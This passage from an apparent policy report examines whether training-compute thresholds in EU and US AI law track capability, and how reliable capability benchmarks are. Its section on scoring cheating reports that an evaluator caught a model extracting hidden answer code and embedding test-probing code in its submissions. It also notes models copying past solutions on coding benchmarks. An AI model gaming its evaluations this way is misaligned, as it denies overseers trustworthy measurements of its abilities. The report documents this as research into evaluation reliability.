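| Hospital | 10 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10^22 | 0.06% | No |
| Software company | 2 trillion tokens | 4.9 × 10^24 | 13% | No |
| AI laboratory | 6 trillion tokens | 1.5 × 10^25 | 38% | Yes |

Recital 109 limits a new provider's duties to its modification of the model, so the laboratory could add a description of its new training data and methods to Meta's existing documentation.

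The calculation requires the original model's training compute, which many developers keep secret. If the modifier doesn't know the figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. The software company in the table would then become a provider for the same work on the same model, simply because the original developer published less.

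Because the test is relative, it also allows larger modifications as models grow. A company could use 3 × 10^26 operations to modify a model that took 10^27 to train and stay below a third, even though the modification alone would use thirty times the compute that triggers the EU's systemic-risk presumption. Three firms could also modify a model in turn, each adding 20 percent of the original compute, for a total of 60 percent without any of them reaching a third.

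### What computation counts

The total computation for the 10^25 presumption is hard to calculate. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) highlights the wording of Recital 111, which counts computation for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment".

Suppose a developer uses 8.6 × 10^24 operations for pre-training (the first large run), 0.9 × 10^24 to generate artificial training text and 0.7 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. None of these reaches the threshold on its own, but the total is 1.02 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. Under the recital's wording, the total would exclude computation used for tests that only measure the model's abilities and for customers' requests after release.

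It is less certain whether safety training should count, because teaching a model to refuse requests for weapons does not obviously enhance its capabilities. If it does count, a careful developer could push a model over the threshold by doing more of it. Pistillo and Villalobos consider it undesirable to count every small amount of fine-tuning and note that the word "cumulative" leaves open whether the law requires this.

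The guidelines also cover techniques that turn one model into another, including distillation, quantisation (storing parameters less precisely to save memory) and merging the parameters of several models. Meyers and colleagues explain that if the original provider uses these techniques, or somebody does so on its behalf, the result legally counts as part of the original model's life cycle rather than as a new model. A company therefore can't take a large model out of the systemic-risk category by releasing a compressed copy. The principle does not extend to an unconnected company that distils the same model, so two equally dangerous small models can differ in legal status depending on who made them.

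### Adding a check for new risk

A ratio of compute measures how much training a company did to modify a model, but a small amount of training can have large effects. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a language model's performance on various tasks with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original training compute. Removing a model's safeguards might take even less.

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina in Germany, and Holweg, of Oxford's business school, propose a hybrid test. It combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured search for risks that a modification introduces or makes worse. They borrow an engineering method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which a company lists the ways a product could fail and rates each one by its severity, its likely frequency and how easily somebody would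 notice it.

If an insurer fine-tunes a model on biased past decisions about who may buy car insurance, the model could learn to turn away the same groups of customers, even if the training uses only a thousandth of a percent of the original compute. A compute ratio doesn't measure this risk, but a scan for consequences should detect it. The scan could also help a company that uses a lot of compute to make a harmless change, such as teaching a model a rare language.

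Consequence scanning adds a standard to a rule, and it has the usual advantages and drawbacks of a standard. One drawback is less certainty. The hospital in the table above can do the one-third calculation in a minute, but two careful companies might disagree about whether a modification has amplified a risk.

A test of modifications will also miss some dangerous adaptations. In another of Hacker and Holweg's examples, a maintenance assistant looks up repair instructions in a company's documents and gives workers outdated advice. Nobody has changed the model's parameters, so the extra training compute is zero. The problem is in the documents, and a rule about how the system is used would address it better.

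The answer also affects who pays for harm. Hacker and Holweg want a company that becomes a new provider under the AI Act to count as a new manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. Companies would then face one test instead of two, but a company that met it would take on documentation duties and could also have to compensate people harmed by a defect.

### Four gaps in the drafting

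Pistillo and Villalobos support compute thresholds but look for ways a developer could get a more capable model without crossing one. Before Trump revoked Biden's order, they compared it with the AI Act and SB 1047 and found four gaps. The legal question is whether a drafter can write language that covers each technique, which is separate from the technical question of how much the technique weakens the link between compute and capability.

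| Technique | What the texts left open | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Biden's order did not say whether it counts; SB 1047 counted it only if the original model was already covered | Count it if it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Model reuse, including distillation | None of the three dealt with a reused model whose starting model is below the threshold | Cover the new model if its "teacher" is covered, or lower the threshold about tenfold |
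| Model expansion | None adjusted for the compute saved | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth |
| Extra inference compute | None counted it | Convert it into an equivalent amount of training compute |

The 15 percent figure for fine-tuning comes from a scaling law. Prediction error varies by about 1 percent for reasons unrelated to training, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a fall of 2 percent as evidence of real improvement. If error falls with the 0.15 power of compute, the necessary increase is

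(1 / 0.98)^(1 / 0.15) ≈ 1.144

or 14.4 percent, which they round up. The result depends heavily on the exponent. With 0.05, the figure from early scaling research, the increase would be about 50 percent. The exemption for smaller amounts can also produce odd results. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1.2 × 10^25 has a total above 10^26, but the fine-tuning is only 13 percent of the original and so wouldn't count. California chose a simpler solution in SB 53, which adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to the original total.

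Model reuse is harder to define. Besides distillation, it includes "kickstarting", in which trained software agents demonstrate a task to a new one, and "reincarnation", in which a developer uses an earlier agent to speed up its successor's training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such methods cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten, and they would lower the threshold for models made this way to 10^25 in America and 10^24 in the EU. The estimate is rough because the tenfold savings for kickstarting and reincarnation come from reinforcement-learning agents, not language models, and several of the distillation examples show that a student was smaller than its teacher, not that it was equally capable. In the experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a reduction by a factor of two and a half.

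Their other remedy, covering every model distilled from a covered model, avoids the estimate but is too broad. A weak model that summarises messages on a phone would be subject to the full duties if it had been distilled from a frontier model. The remedy would, however, deal with a developer that keeps a large model secret and sells only a distilled version. The Commission's later guidelines treat that version as part of the original model's life cycle, although the original's legal status is uncertain if the developer never releases it.

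In model expansion, a developer copies a trained model's parameters into a larger model and then trains the larger model, which learns faster than it would from random values. Published compute savings range from 20 to 76 percent. If the small model took 7 × 10^24 operations and the enlarged one another 6 × 10^24, the EU's cumulative count would probably include both and reach 1.3 × 10^25. However, an expanded model with a total below the 10^25 threshold could still perform like an ordinary model above it. The proposed remedy is to lower the threshold to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 if the regulator wants to allow for the largest savings.

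Inference causes the most trouble because it happens after training, each time somebody uses the model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute for each request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. They would treat a model trained with 10^24 operations as if it had used 10^26 once its inference compute rose by three orders of magnitude, from 10^11 to 10^14 per request. (Their own example goes to 10^15, which is four orders of magnitude, not the three they state.)

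A statute whose threshold included the compute used to answer requests would have to specify whose requests count. If a developer sold a model with a normal setting and a customer changed it to run a thousand times longer on each request, the customer's change would push the model over the threshold. The developer might not know, and it could hardly have notified the Commission before training. A drafter could base the threshold on the highest setting the developer offers, but anyone who downloads an open model can exceed that setting.

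All four remedies replace a plain count of compute with an estimate of how much a developer would have needed by ordinary methods. This loses some of the count's appeal, since lawyers would have to argue about equivalence as well as arithmetic. In the EU, the Commission can instead leave the threshold alone and designate a particular model that concerns it under Annex XIII. A state whose law relies only on a fixed threshold has more reason than the EU to correct the count.

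### What to record and what to watch

For companies, these disputes are largely about record-keeping. The law firm WilmerHale noted that providers must document their compute estimates and keep the error within 30 percent. A developer therefore needs a running total that separates the compute used for pre-training, generating artificial training data, fine-tuning and testing, because some of these count toward the threshold and others may not.

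A company that modifies someone else's model should also record which version it started from, the original training compute and its source, and every later round of training. It has good reason to ask for the compute figure in its contract with the original developer, because a much lower limit applies if nobody can work it out. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping an unmodified copy of the original. If the modified model later gives harmful advice, the company can ask both versions the same question and compare the answers, which will help it show whose work caused the fault.

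Compute estimates near a threshold need the most attention. Suppose a company estimates that it has used 1.1 × 10^25 operations to modify Llama 3.1 405B, which is below the limit of 1.27 × 10^25. If that estimate is 30 percent too low, the true figure is about 1.57 × 10^25, and the company is already a provider. The company also has to watch for changes to the one-third test, because the Commission can revise its guidelines without amending the Act.

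## Whether training compute still tracks capability

Even a well-drafted compute threshold will sort models badly if the most capable ones no longer take the most compute to train. The EU had good reason to think that capability tracked training compute when it adopted the 10^25 FLOP presumption. Developers have since found several ways to improve a model that add little to its training compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took much less training compute than the weaker model before it.

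### What scaling laws predict

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind published one of the best-known scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's scale to its prediction error:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the error that remains however large the model gets, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They came from different training data than Meta's, but they can illustrate the difference between the two Llama 3.1 models on either side of the EU threshold. The formula gives an error of 1.86 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.82 for the 405-billion-parameter one, a reduction of about 2 percent for six times as much compute.

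A regulator can't tell from the formula what that 2 percent allows a model to do. Caputo (2025) notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that prediction error correlates reasonably well with performance on economically valuable tasks, but he accepts, as Hooker does, that particular abilities can appear unexpectedly.

Test scores usually follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. They stay near chance while models are too weak for the test, then rise, and then level off near the maximum. A developer whose small models all fail a test of hacking skill therefore can't easily tell whether the next model will fail too.

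Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. Within a family of models that share the same training methods and data, they expect the score to rise with the logarithm of compute:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here C is capability, F is training compute, k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. A legal threshold is a fixed value of F. If developers find better methods, b rises and a model just below the threshold becomes more capable at the same FLOP count.

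Epoch AI publishes an updated version of this score as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. When the index began, a five-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

### Compute and test scores in 809 models

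In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, MIT researchers Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) ran the largest recent test of the link between compute and capability. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and used a regression to separate the effect of compute from the effects of release date and developer. On average, a model that would otherwise have scored 50 percent scored about 69 percent with ten times the compute, after a correction for guessing.

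Compute explained only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, but it mattered much more for the best ones. Mertens and colleagues attributed 77 percent of the score of Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first part of the period they studied, to compute. The figure was 88 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model in the last part. The best models had used so much more compute than the rest that differences in method counted for less.

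Efficiency varied widely even within a company. After adjusting for release date, a developer's least efficient models (at the 10th percentile) needed 41 times as much compute as its most efficient ones (at the 90th) to reach the same capability. An efficient model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, could therefore match an inefficient one trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the American threshold.

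The result for the best models depends on rough estimates, because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^26. With Epoch AI's estimate and the same regression coefficient, compute would still account for most of GPT-4.5's lead over Llama 2 70B, about 2.1 of the 2.5 points on the study's logarithmic scale.

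A more serious limitation is that the main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Ho and colleagues found that every model to advance the frontier between October 2024 and their study was a reasoning model. The 88 percent figure therefore describes the best model of an older type. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models, compute remained the largest factor but explained less of the progress at the frontier.

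### Reasoning training

Developers turned to reasoning models partly because of doubts about pre-training, the initial large training run. In early 2025, Caputo cited reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been disappointed by their latest large runs, and that some researchers blamed a shortage of good training text.

Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its steps, and a program checks the answers. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The model learns to break problems into parts, check its work and try another approach when it gets stuck. The method works best in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the result.

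In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compared GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Scores rose from 48 to 77 percent on GPQA-diamond's science questions and from 50 to 95 percent on difficult mathematics problems. Epoch thinks that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, and that the same amount of extra pre-training would have made almost no difference. Both claims are educated guesses, since OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o. Some of the improvement came from letting o1 do more computation for each answer.

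DeepSeek provides a better-documented case. By Epoch's figures, its V3 model took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and scores 133.1 on the ECI. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, took 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 139.9, so it gained nearly seven points with about 6 percent more compute. The true increase in compute may be larger, because another Epoch estimate puts the reinforcement learning for a sister model, R1-Zero, at a fifth of its base model's pre-training. Either increase is small compared with the one between OpenAI's original GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, which took 18 times as much compute and scores 12 points higher.

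Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that reasoning methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. The estimate is rough and varies with the benchmark. Suppose a developer once needed 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and 10^24 of later training, for a total of 1.01 × 10^26, just above the American threshold. With reasoning methods, the developer needs only 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and the same 10^24 of later training. The total falls to 1.1 × 10^25, which is above only the EU threshold. A model that once needed half as much compute would now be below both thresholds.

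This mismatch may shrink as developers scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning. In 2025 Epoch reported that the compute for it was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. In the example above, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute brings the total to 2 × 10^25, and another tenfold increase brings it to 1.1 × 10^26. That would put the model over the American threshold, provided the law counts reinforcement learning. But Epoch notes that existing rules leave out the compute used to train the separate reward models that grade the model's attempts.

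### Compute spent on each answer

A reasoning model also uses more compute to answer each question. Producing a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so a model with 50 billion parameters uses about 10^14 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 10^16 FLOP, a hundred times more, though its training compute is the same.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that using ten to a hundred times more compute in training can reduce the compute needed for each answer about tenfold. If the tradeoff works equally well in reverse, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 or more by using ten times the compute per answer. The tradeoff probably has limits, since a model that lacks essential knowledge may not be able to make up for it with more computation.

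Inference uses compute on every request, so someone running a million difficult requests needs a lot of hardware. This provides some protection against large-scale misuse, but little against a person who needs one good answer, because a modern AI chip can perform 10^16 operations in less than a minute.

Tools can raise a model's performance without extra training. Epoch reports that OpenAI's o3 did much better on a test when it could use tools than when it couldn't, and that Anthropic's Claude Code makes an ordinary Claude model far better at programming by connecting it to other software. A threshold based on the model alone does not account for these additions.

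### Distillation

In ordinary pre-training, the model learns from a single correct next token at each step. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from the probabilities that a larger "teacher" assigned to every possible next token. For example, after "The patient has a high", the student learns that "temperature" and "fever" are both likely and "bicycle" is not. The student gets more information from each piece of text, so it needs less compute to reach a given level of capability.

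DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch. A full count would include the compute used to train the teacher, to produce the probabilities the student learned from, and to train the student. Epoch says policies typically count only the student's training.

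Meta's Llama 4 Maverick shows how much difference distillation can make. Meta trained it alongside a much larger teacher model called Behemoth. Epoch estimates that Maverick's own training took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of what Llama 3.1 405B took, yet Maverick scores 133.1 on the ECI, compared with 129.1 for the older model. Maverick is far below the EU threshold, while Epoch estimates that Behemoth used more than 6 × 10^25 FLOP, over three times as much as GPT-4. Distillation doesn't explain the whole improvement, because Meta also had nine months between the two models to improve its other methods. Maverick's score may also be inflated, since Epoch sees some evidence that developers of freely downloadable models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do.

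A developer can also have one model write training text for another. Generating such text with GPT-4o used about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4. The EU counts this compute toward its threshold, but Biden's executive order did not.

Distillation weakens a compute threshold more for later models than for the first model with a given ability. Someone must first train a strong teacher model, which usually takes a lot of compute. A regulator that examines the teacher can learn about a dangerous ability early, but may never hear that an unconnected company has used the teacher to train a student model with the same ability.

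### Algorithmic efficiency

Developers also find better ways to do ordinary training, through cleaner data, improved model designs and better settings. Researchers measure this progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach a fixed level of performance. If the requirement falls by a factor of g every year, the compute needed after t years is

F(t) = F(0) / g^t

A 2024 estimate put g at about 3. Ho and colleagues put it at about 6 and consider anything from 1 to 50 possible. The table applies these rates to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

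| Yearly efficiency gain | Reduction after three years | Compute needed after three years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 10^26 | Never |
| 3 times | 27-fold | 3.7 × 10^24 | About 25 months |
| 6 times | 216-fold | 4.6 × 10^23 | About 15 months |
| 50 times | 125,000-fold | 8 × 10^20 | About 7 months |

The range is so wide because better methods and more compute usually arrive together, so it's hard to tell which improved a model. Ho and colleagues used families of Llama models to estimate how much compute helps when the methods stay the same, but they could use only three families, with four models each. In the Llama 2 family, compute appears to help a lot, so efficiency would have to improve about 4-fold a year to explain the rest of the progress. In the Llama 3.1 family, compute appears to help less, and efficiency would have to improve about 20-fold a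 year. Ho and colleagues don't know why the families differ, though they are more suspicious of the higher figure.

Mertens and colleagues, using a different method, found that improvements shared across the industry cut the training compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or between 3 and 4 times a year. But their estimate for the middle of the period is as high as for the end, so nearly all the gain had come by then.

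Efficiency gains can be much larger for easier tasks. In the same study, the compute that major developers needed to score 15 percent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold. Some of this apparent gain comes from distillation. The 50-fold figure is based on Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The figure excludes the compute used to train the larger model.

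Prices are an even less reliable guide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a fixed capability has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and performance level. Those figures also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in companies' pricing and heavier training of small models. They show how quickly users gain access to an ability, but a regulator shouldn't use them to calculate how fast a FLOP threshold goes out of date.

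### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 six months later. Each previous generation of GPT had taken roughly a hundred times more compute than the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch estimates that it took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a fifth of its estimate for GPT-4.5. The table compares both models with others, using Epoch's estimates.

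| Model | Release | Training compute | ECI score | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 139.9 | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | 137.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | Yes | No |
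| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 | No | No |

GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, and the margins of error don't overlap. Yet on these estimates, only GPT-4.5 of the two counts as a frontier model under the American statutes. Epoch calls its compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and GPT-5 would cross the American threshold if its true compute were about 50 percent higher. Hooker's examples of small models that beat large ones involved models well below either threshold, while this example involves the leading model of its time.

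tmychow's blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* used eight of Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted, so it was not a technical failure, but OpenAI had a cheaper way to improve its next model, which was reasoning training on a smaller one. Epoch believes OpenAI chose the smaller model because it had neither the time nor the data to apply the new methods at GPT-4.5's scale while competitors were catching up.

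Epoch expected this to be temporary and predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. A reliable training-compute figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing a year later, would test that prediction.

GPT-5 was part of a wider pattern. According to Epoch, most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest training runs grew fivefold every year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score meanwhile began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly coinciding with the rise of reasoning models.

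The companies with the best models still spend enormous amounts on compute. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's research compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final training run took less. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, also from Epoch AI, reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or customers' requests. Counting only one model's training compute leaves out nearly all of these experiments, but a threshold based on a company's research spending, such as the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, would include them.

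### Training across several sites

A developer can now divide a large training run among several data centres, which process different batches of text and exchange their changes to the parameters. The total number of operations stays about the same, so this doesn't weaken the link between compute and capability, but it does make the total harder for anyone else to check.

If a developer divides a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among four cloud companies, each company sees a customer who used 3 × 10^25. If the law requires them to report only customers who use more than 10^26, none has to report the run, although the model is above the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* warns that developers can learn from such a rule exactly how to avoid it. The newsletter's concern is less about OpenAI and its main competitors than about an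 unknown developer with something to hide.

Leading companies already train models across several sites for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips or electricity in one place. No single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, according to OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. But OpenAI could plan its sites to work together. Hiding a training run among unrelated cloud companies would be harder, because the sites have to exchange huge amounts of data quickly and may have different hardware. According to Hyperdimensional, developers could conceivably train models across thousands of sites but are unlikely to do so on millions of people's personal devices.

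One cloud company's bills may cover only a quarter of a developer's total compute, which undercuts Heim and Koessler's argument that those bills could confirm the total. Regulators could close most of this gap by adding up each customer's use across all providers, but they would need common records and a way to link accounts that one customer holds under different company names.

### The frontier and a fixed level of danger

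There is much better evidence that training compute identifies the models at the frontier than that it identifies every model above a fixed level of danger. Supporters of compute thresholds sometimes treat these two claims as one.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have caught GPT-4, GPT-4.5, Grok 4 and GPT-5, along with many less capable models. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP is less reliable, since it probably missed GPT-5. Epoch still expects frontier capabilities to appear among the developers that spend the most on compute, and it thinks training compute can be used to identify models that deserve scrutiny, even if it can't be used to rank them. But both thresholds are becoming harder to evaluate. Epoch lists no training compute for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all released in 2026, so outsiders can't tell how well either threshold sorts the newest closed models.

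The second claim fails because capabilities spread from frontier models to models trained with less compute. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about a tenth of the compute. Epoch's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP puts it below the EU threshold of 10^25, though the total might reach the threshold if it included work that Epoch leaves out, such as generating training text. The Commission could designate a model like this, but would not have been alerted to it by the FLOP count.

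Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. Epoch earlier estimated three months. The real gap may be longer. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on Epoch's test of reasoning about furniture assembly, which depends on understanding photographs. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't easily train for, and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Adjusting Epoch's four-month estimate by that factor would give a gap of nearly eight months.

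If a closed model first showed a dangerous ability in January, an open-weight model might therefore have it between May and September. A compute threshold could give the authorities those four to eight months to study the ability and strengthen defences against it, for instance by fixing vulnerable software. After that, anyone could run and modify models with the ability, and some of those models would be too small to cross the threshold. A regulator could find these smaller models only by testing for the ability itself.

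## Whether capability can be measured well enough to trigger duties

To find smaller models with a dangerous ability, a regulator needs tests good enough to decide which providers have legal duties. Researchers usually ask less of a benchmark. A developer comparing two of its own models can repeat a test or read the answers if a score looks odd. But a legal threshold imposes duties on one provider and not on a competitor whose model scores just below the threshold, so a provider could challenge its score in court.

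A test that triggers duties should meet four requirements:

- Anyone who runs it on the same model gets the same result.
- Neither the provider nor the model can easily manipulate the result.
- The result is available before the model can do harm.
- The score reflects an ability that matters for the harm.

Training compute does fairly well on the first three and poorly on the last. Evidence from 2026 suggests that current capability tests have trouble with all four.

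### One model, several scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the aim by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. The model plays through a harness, which is software that shows it each new screen, passes its moves to the game and determines how much of the earlier play the model can still see.

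ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. Scores also varied with reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

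| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If a law imposed duties at 50 percent, it would cover Astra at every setting with the Provider Adapter but only at the top three settings with the Standard harness.

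OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

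Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 percent on that harness, which is still a large improvement.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores because the one from the Standard harness compares models under the same conditions, while the other measures what a model can do with its provider's own features. A regulator concerned about danger has good reason to want the second score, since OpenAI uses the same features in its products. But relying on that score would mean that each company designs part of its own test.

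A law could instead specify the harness. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prescribe the prompting method and the number of runs for their proposed EU capability score, along with a basic set of tools for running commands and editing code in longer tasks. They argue that the tools don't have to be the best available, because the regulator only needs to compare models. This works if a basic harness holds every model back about equally, but less well if some companies train their models to rely on features that the harness lacks, as OpenAI does.

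### How to score cheating

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found a different problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the tests it had to pass.

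METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The interval in the second row is wide because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. A law with a 40-hour threshold would cover Sol or exempt it depending on the scoring rule, which few legislators would think to specify.

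Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do a programmer's job, but less sense when applying a law about cyberattacks, because a model that breaks into the hidden parts of its own test has shown some of the ability the law is about.

METR considers none of its three figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark results from OpenAI, and from the long-term trend in AI progress, that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Experts could therefore reach a judgement without a usable number, but an automatic legal threshold would have needed one.

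### Errors in the tests

A repeatable score can still be wrong if the test is faulty. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 repair tasks from public software projects, and a program marks each repair by running tests that the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers audited 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). One task required a function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a correct repair that used another name would fail.

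If all 82 tasks were impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score on the benchmark would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

Other errors push scores up. The tasks and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. OpenAI tested one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their original solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that the company thought almost impossible. A regulator who saw only the final score could not tell how far the two kinds of error cancelled out.

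OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and human engineers found 249. The top score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A score of 80.3 percent means passing 587 tasks, but even by the lower count of errors only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the passes must have come from broken tasks. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to catch an incomplete repair. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

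Benchmarks can contain such errors even when experts write the questions and most are kept private. Mathematicians wrote and checked the problems in FrontierMath, most of which are private. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported 135 corrections and 12 removals, which together affected 42 percent of the original 350 problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, which would be awkward if a law used the benchmark to classify OpenAI's models.

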